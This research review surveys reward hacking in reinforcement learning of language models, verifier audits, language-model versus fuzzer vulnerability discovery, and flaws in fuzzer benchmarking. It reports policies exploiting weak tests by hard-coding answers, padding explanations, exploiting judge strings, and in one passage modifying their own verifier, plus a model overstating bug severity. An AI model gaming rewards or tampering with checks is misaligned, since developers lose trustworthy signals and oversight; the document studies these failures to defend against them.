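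Liu and colleagues' model often refused when they asked it to hack the system and find a loophole. It almost never refused when they asked it to maximise its score under the same rules, even though the resulting plans exploited loopholes.

In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit verifier flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The researchers used many variations of RL to train the models on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of deliberate verifier flaw. Each type has its own faulty verifier, and a secure verifier acts as the oracle. Many of the false acceptances were genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty verifier's tests missed.

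EleutherAI then fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find them, each succeeding in about 35 percent of cases. They differed greatly in how readily they found exploits without being asked. GPT-OSS 20B still succeeded in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen succeeded in less than 5 percent.

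A training run that reveals no exploits may therefore reflect the model's habits more than the quality of the verifier. In the earlier discovery formula, an explicit request raises p, the chance that one attempt is an exploit. If it raises p sevenfold, as it may have done for Qwen, the search needs about a seventh as many attempts.

### Language models against fuzzers on ordinary software

Ordinary software allows a more direct comparison with fuzzers, because fuzzers have run on many open-source projects for years. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, some of them in projects that fuzzers had tested for millions of hours.

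One bug was in CGIF, a library for GIF images, which assumed that compressing data always makes it smaller. The model found that filling the compression algorithm's symbol table forces it to insert extra codes, which can make the output larger than the input and overflow the memory set aside for it. A fuzzer would have to produce the right sequence of operations by chance.

Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain that FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice". A frame with 65,536 slices has a real slice with that number, and this collision makes FFmpeg write outside its memory. Normal videos have a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that mutates them would have to add tens of thousands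 more. Several hundred runs of the model on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found this flaw and several others.

These reports come from the company that makes the models, but Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, supports the main point. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 Firefox vulnerabilities found in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says that some of the less serious findings were like those fuzzers usually find, while others were kinds of logic error that fuzzers had not uncovered. The severity of the later Mythos findings is less certain. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* describes 27 findings, and the model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one.

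This evidence does not establish that a language model finds more flaws than a fuzzer in code that neither has tested. Developers had already fixed the flaws that fuzzers found, so most of those remaining were ones that fuzzers are bad at finding. A newly written verifier has not been fuzzed, and a fuzzer may still find many of its flaws with fewer resources than a language model would need.

*LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) compares its language-model tester with OSS-Fuzz, giving each three hours per library. The tester reached more code in most libraries. It did especially well where inputs need a strict format, such as JSON, because the language model had already learned the format. However, three hours is a short run for a fuzzer, and reaching more code doesn't necessarily mean finding more bugs.

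The most practical option may be to combine them. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) uses language models to pick out suspicious code and a coverage-guided fuzzer to test it. It found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects that OSS-Fuzz already covered, and maintainers have confirmed 26. Mozilla also built a model-driven bug finder on top of its fuzzing infrastructure, according to its article *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

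Exploits found by a similar combination for verifiers would be harder to confirm. Both Anthropic teams concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to confirm, since the program crashes or a sanitizer reports the error. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues had no false alarms on FFmpeg for this reason. False acceptances cause no crash, so a language model that attacks a verifier can produce plausible exploits much faster than anyone can confirm them.

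## Do flaws found before training predict what a policy exploits?

A search before training can list outputs that a verifier wrongly accepts, but the policy may never produce most of them. If developers could tell which flaws the policy will exploit, they could repair those first. To test this, several studies from 2026 audited a verifier, trained a policy against it and compared the flaws the audit found with those the policy exploited.

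### The same tasks with weak and strong tests

Rajan counted coding tasks whose tests accept a wrong solution, but did not train a model on them. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. Each exercise has about three tests, and MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Zhang used two training setups that differed only in the reward. One rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the extra tests. Each setup had five runs of 400 steps.

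Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and ran both sets of tests on them. The leakiness of a task is:

leakiness = (programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones) / (programs that pass the original tests)

If 10 of the 16 programs pass the original tests and 3 of those 10 fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.3. Zhang calculated the same fraction for the programs that earned rewards during training, which used the original tests to assign rewards. Across 216 tasks, the two fractions had a Spearman correlation of 0.80, where 1 means they rank the tasks in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged as leaky, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the other tasks.

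Faults in the extra tests may explain part of this agreement. If an extra test rejects correct code, it makes the task look leaky in both the audit and training. Zhang therefore reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.57 percent were wrong. The rest included correct programs that a faulty test had rejected and programs that ran into resource limits. Because the programs come from a limited number of tasks, the true share of wrong programs could plausibly be from 36 to 61 percent. The figure was 69 percent under an earlier version of the review rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

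The audit also missed some leaks. During training, wrong programs passed on 74 tasks that had looked clean in the audit. Such misses are expected with so few samples. If 2.1 percent of the passing programs for a task are wrong, 14 passing samples will all be correct about 74 percent of the time.

### Selection of existing mistakes

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on 292 held-out tasks, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

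Zhang concludes that training mostly selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new exploits. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not clearly grow, going from 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 percent in the last.

The starting models made the same errors. Zhang sampled three of them on 11 persistent errors. On nine of the 11, programs that passed the original tests gave the typical wrong output at least as often before training as after. On the most common error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy was not repeating a single program.

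Training did give the policy an incentive to exploit the weak tests. In about 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so only programs that failed them received positive advantage. The errors differed from task to task, which is probably why they didn't spread.

*Wrong the Same Way* tests this explanation more directly. Its verifier accepts the correct answer and certain wrong strings. The researchers held the false acceptance rate constant and varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string. Hacking increased when more prompts shared it. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, because a reward on one prompt could no longer affect the others. True accuracy differed by up to 38 points between two repairs that removed the same number of errors. A developer who ranks flaws only by the number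 of false acceptances could therefore repair less harmful flaws first.

Deng and colleagues saw a similar difference in coding tasks that showed the model some example tests. Among programs that passed only the examples, ordinary mistakes were fairly common at the start of training and hard-coded answers were much rarer. Hard-coding still came to dominate as training continued, presumably because the same trick works on many tasks.

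Zhang's result may not hold for larger models. A model with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters may be unable to work out how to exploit weak tests, while a more capable one might exploit them deliberately. The tasks were also short, and 400 steps may be too few for a rare exploit to spread. Zhang addressed the last point by training two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B, for 800 steps, and again found no growth. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because an increase of four percentage points would have gone undetected about 63 percent of the time.

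### How often the policy tries an exploit

For a trick that works on many tasks, its frequency in the starting policy matters as much as the verifier's tendency to accept it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a measure called exposure, the expected number of times per training step that the policy produces the trick and gets rewarded:

exposure = rollouts per step × frequency in the starting policy × share accepted

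Suppose training uses 256 rollouts per step. A string that appears in 2 percent of outputs and that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1. A string that appears in 0.5 percent of outputs and is accepted 90 percent of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The policy should exploit the more frequent string first, even though the judge accepts the other at a higher rate.

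This prediction was correct in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit in 6 of them, and how often the policy produced each string identified it in 2. Lyu and colleagues then trained six more runs in which the string with the highest exposure differed from the most frequent string or from the one the judge accepted most often. They recorded their predictions beforehand, and all six were right. However, they had deliberately taught the policy to produce the strings, and the measure can rank only patterns that researchers already know.

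A fuzzer can measure how often a verifier accepts a trick, but not how often the policy would try it. Lyu and colleagues estimated the second rate from 4,000 samples of the starting policy, about 5 percent of the number generated in one training run. A developer could do the same to decide which of the flaws found by a fuzzer to repair first.

### Predicting the kind of damage from the verifier alone

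*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an audit can predict without the policy. The task is to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data, with 124,416 possible combinations. A computer can check every combination, so the researchers know exactly which features determined each decision.

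They define a minimal sufficient reason as a set of features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and from which no feature can be removed. Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one such reason. Recall, R, is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason gives the highest value. The true score, apart from penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision, is:

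true score = 2PR / (P + R)

One of their faulty verifiers, the sufficiency verifier, checks only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision. Suppose three features form the only minimal sufficient reason for blocking a request, and compare two explanations:

| Explanation | P | R | True score | Sufficiency verifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites two of the three features | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
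| Cites all three and five irrelevant ones | 0.375 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | +0.45 |

The 0.70 is an assumed score for a nearly sufficient explanation. The other row has the same scores as a real output from late in training, which cited eight features when only three mattered.

The verifier scores the worse explanation higher here. Selection error is how often this happens across pairs of outputs whose true scores differ, counting a tie in the verifier's scores as half an error. The gap is the verifier's score minus the true score, and it averages about +0.18 for these two explanations. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if its average gap is positive and pessimistic if negative. They calculated both measures from template explanations, so the audit needed no policy.

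They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start, and training with the exact verifier raised it to 0.871 on average. These are some of the results with faulty verifiers (two final scores mean two runs):

| What the verifier does | Selection error | Average gap | Result | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | Padding | 0.667, 0.639 |
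| Checks only recall | 0.193 | +0.052 | Padding | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | Saturation | 0.714 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.192 | −0.060 | Dilution | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses a language model to read citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | No harm | 0.865 |
| Lacks one access rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | No harm | 0.875, 0.840 |

Padding means the policy learned to cite extra features, which these two verifiers don't penalise. Saturation means almost every rollout got full marks, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps. In the dilution runs, random errors weakened the training signal without favouring a particular trick. The verifiers that did no harm scored explanations inaccurately but mostly ranked them correctly, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking.

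The audit alone can't distinguish padding from saturation, since both occurred with optimistic verifiers that often ranked outputs wrongly. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore add a short pilot run to measure how often all the rewards in a group are equal. They also calculated the audit figures in this table after the first set of training runs, so the later replication with different software and models is a fairer test. The replication produced the same four kinds of result, and the sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, seven by a statistically clear margin.

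The size of the damage was much harder to predict. For the first set of runs, the researchers fitted the formula:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with unequal rewards

Damage is the drop in true score compared with training on the exact verifier. For one sufficiency run, the formula gives damage of 0.21 (1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547), and the actual figure was 0.204. In the replication, the best value of β for optimistic verifiers was only 0.565. Damage from the sufficiency verifier averaged 0.218 in the first set but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the replication. Differences in numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters did not explain this.

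The damage depended on the starting policy. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave a Phi model more preparatory training, the damage from the same verifier rose from 0.017 to 0.087. Auditing the verifier alone can't show that a more competent policy will exploit it more successfully.

### Exploitation that grows during training

Exploitation can grow substantially when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model, called the verifier, judges which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models checked the verifier's verdicts.

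Every 25 steps, the study measured what share of the criteria that the verifier had started crediting since the previous check were rejected by all three judges. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

Some of the increase may reflect slower progress, because a policy that has stopped improving deserves fewer new credits. But the policy trained with the weak verifier also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving. Exploitation on medical questions grew similarly in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, although Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration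 only once.

An audit of the starting policy could have predicted some of this. On that policy's answers, the weak verifier wrongly credited 10 percent of the medical criteria and 20 percent of the science criteria, compared with about 5 percent for the strong verifier. Throughout training, roughly a third of the verifiers' errors came from crediting answers that met only part of a criterion, a third from crediting claims that the answer never stated, and a third from crediting answers that covered the right topic without making the required point. The audit could not have shown how far the policy would come to rely on these errors.

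It would also have missed flaws in the rubrics themselves. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much wordier. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded including something, so the policy had little reason to leave anything out. An oracle that applies the same rubric can't detect this problem.

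### The same loophole under different training conditions

According to Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), reward hacking is a problem of training dynamics as well as specification. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on writing tasks and secretly added a bonus for a particular word. For a story about an ancient forest, more common words spread faster:

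| Word | Share of outputs before training | Steps until half the outputs contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent by step 100, and Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare for training to amplify, but the experiment did not test very rare hacks. The three lowest percentages match one, two and three occurrences in 640 samples, so the true frequency of "Tuesday" is very uncertain. Even 0.16 percent is 16 times as common as one in 10,000. If each step used 128 rollouts, a word with a frequency of one in 10,000 would appear only about once in 100 steps.

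How soon the model learned to exploit the hidden bonus depended on the difficulty of the visible task. The bonus for the word "silver" was the same in each case. When the model had to satisfy every formatting rule to earn the visible reward, half the outputs contained the word after 38 steps. This took 77 steps when the visible reward was the average over seven rules, which let the model improve gradually, and 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted. If a task is almost impossible or already solved, its rewards barely differ between rollouts, so the hidden bonus supplies most of the training signal.

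One attempted repair made the problem worse. Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, but this made the visible task harder, and the model started using the word sooner.

These results don't contradict Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation occurred only on hard tasks. In the Llama experiment, adding the secret word to a good answer earned extra reward, whereas a false acceptance usually earns no more than a correct answer.

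SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to their training runs, can also forecast when exploits will dominate under given training conditions. For each task, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and any other output. After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted when exploits would reach half of all rollouts for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its typical error was 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate based on five real runs under the same conditions. But SimHack needs earlier runs that contain the exploit, so it can't predict one that nobody has seen.

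Chance also limits how well anyone can predict a single run. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

### Estimating exploits too rare to sample

By the earlier rule of thumb (3/p), a developer needs about 3 million samples to be fairly sure of seeing an exploit that a policy produces once in a million attempts. EleutherAI tried to estimate such low frequencies with importance sampling, which draws samples from a model that exploits more often and then corrects for the difference.

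The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on examples of exploits. This copy, called the donor, wrote the opening of the reasoning for each problem, and the model under test continued from there. For one problem, the estimated frequency of exploits is:

p̂ = (1/m) × Σ E_i × p(y_i) / q(y_i)

Here m is the number of attempts, y_i is the opening used in attempt i, and E_i is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The opening's probability is p(y_i) under the model being tested and q(y_i) under the donor.

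Suppose the donor writes ten openings, each with a probability of 1 in 100 under the donor and 1 in a million under the tested model, so the ratio p/q is 0.0001. If two of the ten attempts end in exploits, the estimate is (2 × 0.0001) / 10 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. By the same rule of thumb, direct sampling would take about 150,000 attempts.

The estimate can be far too low if the donor rarely writes the openings that usually lead to exploits. For instance, the tested model might also produce an exploit once in 1,000 attempts after ordinary reasoning. If none of the ten openings resembles that reasoning, the estimate is still 1 in 50,000.

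EleutherAI ran into this problem with GPT-OSS-20B. At the first checkpoint, the estimated exploit rate was about 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. Early estimates were generally too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000. At a slightly later checkpoint, 62.5 percent of the exploits followed reasoning without any words such as "cheat" or "bypass". Early exploits were often accidents, and deliberate ones became common only later, so a search that asks a model to cheat may miss the exploits that a policy first stumbles on.

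The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. Growth in the estimates over about the first 14 training steps perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later became common from ten in which it did not. But this test was easy because most of the ten came from models trained on unrelated data. EleutherAI also trained the models on examples of exploits rather than with RL, so it is unclear whether the method would work in an ordinary RL run.

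### Exploits that emerge as the policy changes

Exposure predicts the first exploit but not necessarily the next one. In two runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy first exploited a lone "{", which the judge accepted on 69 percent of problems. The judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86 percent, but the policy initially wrote it less often. If the judge accepts 20 percent of the policy's outputs at the start, both strings do better than average, and the more frequent one spreads first. Once "{" makes up most of each group, average acceptance approaches 69 percent, so "{" loses its advantage but "Thought process:" still has one. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" in both runs.

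A developer who knew both acceptance rates could anticipate such a takeover but not be sure of it. In a run with a different judge and two other strings, the policy had already stopped producing the string that the judge accepted more often, and the first exploit remained dominant.

Some exploits also require skills that the starting policy lacks. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that could modify their own verifier. The policies failed in their early attempts, stopped trying, and later succeeded. An audit at the start would have found only failed attempts, and an audit during the pause might have found no attempts.

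Sampling the starting policy can therefore reveal mistakes it already makes and help identify the exploit it is likely to learn first. It is much less useful for predicting exploits that depend on new skills or that become advantageous only after another exploit has spread. A more capable attacker may find some of these before training. For the rest, a developer can repeat the audit on checkpoints during training, when the policy's behavior has changed but an exploit may not yet be dominant.

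## How reliable are the methods used to evaluate fuzzers?

Many published comparisons of fuzzers are unreliable, even for ordinary software, where a crash is a clear sign of failure. Some researchers made avoidable mistakes, using too few runs or counting the same bug many times. Other problems are harder to avoid, because fuzzing is random and most programs have few bugs to count.

### Faults in 32 early evaluations

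Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers from 2012 to 2018 that proposed improvements to fuzzing. Showing that a new fuzzer beats an old one requires running both many times on a varied set of programs, giving each run enough time, documenting the seeds, counting distinct bugs and using a statistical test to check that the difference is not due to chance. None of the 32 papers met all of these requirements. To find out how much the omissions matter, Klees and colleagues used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL with AFLFast, a modified version that spreads its mutations differently among the saved inputs.

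Two runs of the same fuzzer can give very different results because it chooses mutations at random. Seventeen of the papers did not report how many runs they used, which probably means one. Comparing single runs can favor the wrong fuzzer. On nm, a program that lists the symbols in a compiled file, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800, but the medians over 30 runs of each were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.

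Fifteen papers repeated their runs, but none used a statistical test. On the image converter gif2png, AFLFast found a median of 51 crashes in 24 hours and AFL found 39. Klees and colleagues applied the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks both fuzzers' results together and checks whether one fuzzer's results rank higher than chance would explain. Even with 30 runs of each fuzzer, the difference could have been due to chance.

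Eleven papers used runs of about six hours or less. In one experiment on nm, AFLFast clearly led after six hours, with a median of 4 crashes to AFL's 0, but AFL clearly led after 24 hours, by 14 to 8.

The choice of seed could erase or reverse an apparent advantage. When both fuzzers started from an empty file, AFLFast found 1,239 crashes on nm and AFL found 448. When they started from a small valid program, AFLFast found 24 and AFL found 23. On the video program FFmpeg, AFL found about 380 crashes with coverage feedback and none without it when it started from an empty file. When it started from a valid video, it found 102 with the feedback and 5,000 without. Most of the 32 papers gave few details about their seeds.

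Crash counts are also a poor substitute for bug counts, because many inputs can trigger the same bug. AFL counts a crash as new if the run took a branch that no earlier crash had taken, or skipped one that all earlier crashes had taken. Suppose a program calls the same faulty function whether or not the input starts with "a". It has one bug, but AFL counts two crashes because the two kinds of input take different branches.

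To measure this overcounting, Klees and colleagues took 57,142 crashing inputs for cxxfilt, a program that decodes C++ names, and ran them on 812 versions of the program. Nine bug fixes accounted for nearly all the crashes. Another common method, stack hashing, groups crashes by the last few function calls before the failure. It produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, and about 16 percent of them mixed crashes from different bugs. AFLFast found significantly more crashes than AFL on this program, but its small lead in bugs found could have been chance (p = 0.066).

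The experiments on repetition, run length and seeds all used AFL's crash counts. Klees and colleagues acknowledge that counting bugs instead could have made the differences smaller or larger.

### Correlation is not agreement

Counting distinct bugs takes a lot of work. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran 10 fuzzers on 24 programs, 20 times each, for 23 hours per run. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which an automatic filter and two engineers reduced to 235 distinct bugs. In seven of the programs, no fuzzer found any bugs. Comparing fuzzers by coverage would be much easier, and coverage is relevant because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never executes.

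Böhme and colleagues used two methods to compare coverage with the number of bugs found. They first followed each fuzzer on each program over time and found that the number of bugs rose as coverage rose, with an average correlation of 0.91. They then ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and again by bugs, and the two rankings agreed only moderately, at 0.50.

Both figures are Spearman correlations. For two rankings of n fuzzers without ties, the formula is:

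ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite ones −1. These invented results for five fuzzers give a value of 0.5:

| Fuzzer | Branches covered | Bugs found | Rank by branches | Rank by bugs | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 8,800 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 8,600 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 8,300 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
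| E | 8,000 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Now suppose fuzzer A had covered 7,000 branches and found 1 bug after an hour, and had covered 8,200 and found 3 after six hours. Its coverage and bug count always rose together, so their correlation over time is 1. The same could be true of all five fuzzers even though the one with the most coverage ranks only third at finding bugs.

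One reason for the disagreement is that executing faulty code often doesn't trigger the fault, which may also require particular values or an earlier sequence of operations. Within the first 15 minutes of these experiments, the fuzzers had covered most of the branches they would ever reach, but they continued to find bugs for hours.

Longer runs did not make the two rankings agree better. The number of programs mattered more. With five programs, the measured agreement could range from negligible to very strong, depending on which five the researchers chose.

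### Rankings by bugs are unstable too

The moderate agreement seems to count against coverage, but it could also mean that the ranking by bugs is unreliable. In July 2026, Madadi, Lee and colleagues, in *In Bugs We Trust?*, tested this with split-half reliability, a method that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire measures something consistently. It has four steps:

1. Divide the test programs at random into two equal halves.
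2. Rank the fuzzers separately on each half.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.
4. Repeat with many different divisions (up to 10,000 in this study) and take the average.

To test whether coverage predicts bugs, the same procedure can rank the fuzzers by coverage on one half and by bugs found on the other.

Madadi and colleagues applied the method to most of Böhme and colleagues' data, which came from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers. They also applied it to a new experiment with Magma, a benchmark which puts 138 real bugs from older versions of nine programs back into newer ones.

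| Measure on one half | Measure on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.843 | 0.782 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.373 | 0.603 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.634 | 0.613 |

On FuzzBench, a fuzzer's coverage on one half of the programs predicts its bug-finding rank on the other half much better than the bugs it finds on the first half do. On Magma, coverage and bugs found predict that rank about equally well.

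The FuzzBench data suggest that rankings by bugs are so unstable because a fuzzer may do very well on one program and badly on another. Its rank then depends on which half of the programs contains its best ones. Fuzzers that came first on one half often fell to between fourth and sixth on the other. Testing on more programs would help, but more runs on the same programs would not fix this. With a single program on each side, the agreement between bug rankings was only 0.067, so success on one program barely predicts success on another.

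These figures understate the reliability of the full benchmarks because each half has only half the programs. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2γ / (1 + γ), estimates the full benchmark's reliability from a split-half value γ. For rankings by bugs, it gives about 0.54 on FuzzBench and 0.75 on Magma.

Another standard correction estimates how well coverage and bugs would agree if neither ranking contained noise. It divides their observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two rankings' reliabilities. For Magma this gives 0.613 / √(0.782 × 0.603), or about 0.89. For FuzzBench it gives 1.13, which suggests that the inputs are imprecise, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. Even so, noise in the bug counts may account for much of the disagreement between the two measures.

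This supports using coverage to compare fuzzers, but mainly when they are all trying to increase it, as most of the fuzzers in these experiments were. Klees and colleagues point out that some fuzzers concentrate on suspicious parts of a program instead. Ranking by coverage could underrate those fuzzers.

Coverage rankings also take far less computing time than bug rankings. On FuzzBench, a coverage ranking based on 6 of the 16 programs had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the ranking from the full set, whereas a bug ranking needed 13 programs. Coverage rankings reached the same correlation with the final ranking after one hour, and bug rankings after 21 hours.

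### Did later papers follow the advice?

*SoK* checked a random sample of 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023. Practice had improved since the earlier review, as 37 percent of the papers used the Mann-Whitney test and only 27 percent used runs shorter than 23 hours. But 63 percent used no statistical test, 73 percent gave no measure of uncertainty, and half did not disclose their seeds.

Many papers that did use a test had too few runs for it to be useful. With three runs of each fuzzer, there are 20 ways to divide the six results between the two fuzzers. Only two of these put all of one fuzzer's results above all of the other's, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the difference is. With five runs each, there are 252 ways and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008, but the p-value falls below 0.05 only if the results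 hardly overlap. About 15 percent of the papers used the test with five runs or fewer.

The reviewers also re-examined eight of the papers, mostly by running their software, and could not fully reproduce the claims. These are some of the results:

| Fuzzer | Published claim | Result of the re-examination |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzJIT | 16 to 33% more coverage than a rival | 2 to 12% less |
| DARWIN | Highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs | Highest on 4 of 18 |
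| MemLock | More "unique" crashes than AFL | Three bugs to AFL's four on three programs |
| EcoFuzz | More execution paths than AFL | Fewer branches on all three programs tested |
| SoFi | Seven vulnerabilities in major browser engines | Developers had rejected all seven |

The reviewers chose these papers because something in the evaluation had caught their attention, so the failure rate is weak evidence about fuzzing papers in general. The cases are more useful as examples of what can go wrong.

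DARWIN uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide which mutations to apply. When the reviewers replaced the algorithm with random choices, coverage did not change significantly. Any advantage over AFL may therefore have come from other changes in the software. A comparison with AFL alone could not have revealed this.

FishFuzz's developers measured coverage in a way that favoured their own fuzzer. For every fuzzer, they used a version of the target program that also counted branches in added error-checking code. FishFuzz had saved inputs that reached those branches, while its rivals had discarded such inputs. On cxxfilt, FishFuzz covered 8.44 percent more than its rival AFL++ by this measure, but only 1.69 percent more when the reviewers used a standard version of the program.

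Claims about newly discovered bugs also need checking. The reviewers looked up 339 official vulnerability identifiers that 35 papers cited as evidence of success. Developers had fixed or acknowledged the bugs behind 43 percent of them and ignored those behind another 20 percent. Of the rest, 11 percent were invalid and 26 percent were not yet public.

### Planted bugs are easier to find

Because natural bugs are scarce, some researchers plant artificial ones and count how many each fuzzer finds. The LAVA tool finds parts of the input that the program barely uses and adds code that crashes the program when one of them equals a particular constant. LAVA-M, a set of four programs with such bugs, appeared in 17 percent of the papers that *SoK* reviewed.

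In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on LAVA-M and 16 programs from a bug-finding competition, using more than 83 years of processor time. The fuzzers found 3,421 planted bugs but none of the 50 known natural bugs in the competition programs, although some runs lasted 28 days.

The planted bugs were easier to find partly because LAVA follows a working input through the program and puts bugs along its path, close to code that ordinary inputs already execute. The triggers were also easy to guess. Bundt and colleagues extracted the constants from the compiled programs and gave them to AFL as a dictionary. In one-day runs, AFL found 15 of 861 bugs without the dictionary and 655 with it.

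A newer version of LAVA makes the crash depend on three input values, for example by requiring x × y − z to equal a constant. Some fuzzers set x and y to zero, which leaves a condition on z alone.

Every fuzzer scored zero on the natural bugs, so the experiment can't show whether the fuzzers that found the most planted bugs would also find the most natural ones. It does show that a fuzzer can find a large share of planted bugs and no natural ones, which is also a reason for caution about the bugs Ray planted in verifiers.

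Collections of real bugs such as Magma avoid some of these problems but have others. Böhme and colleagues warn that such collections favour the fuzzers that originally found the bugs and penalise fuzzers that are good at finding bugs others missed. Several old bugs in one program can also hide each other, and developers may tune their fuzzers to a well-known set of bugs.

### How many runs are enough?

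Fuzzers use a random number generator, and researchers can fix its starting value so that it always produces the same sequence. In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues found that this does not make runs identical. AFL++, like its predecessor AFL, prioritizes inputs that run quickly. Small timing differences, caused for instance by the processor's temperature, can therefore change which input it mutates next, after which the runs diverge.

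Zhang and colleagues had AFL++ test an empty function to isolate the effect of the machine. Across 100 runs of 23 hours each on their own server, the number of tests ranged from 536 million to 587 million. With a real target, the compression library zlib, it ranged from 267 million to 1.66 billion, even though they had fixed the random numbers.

Coverage varied much less, but often by enough to change the rankings. The researchers found nine FuzzBench experiments from 2021 that compared the same 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs. Only one program gave the same ranking by median coverage in all nine experiments. In one case, a fuzzer fell from second place to ninth. On the download tool curl, a fuzzer called Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on 25 May and lost to it four days later.

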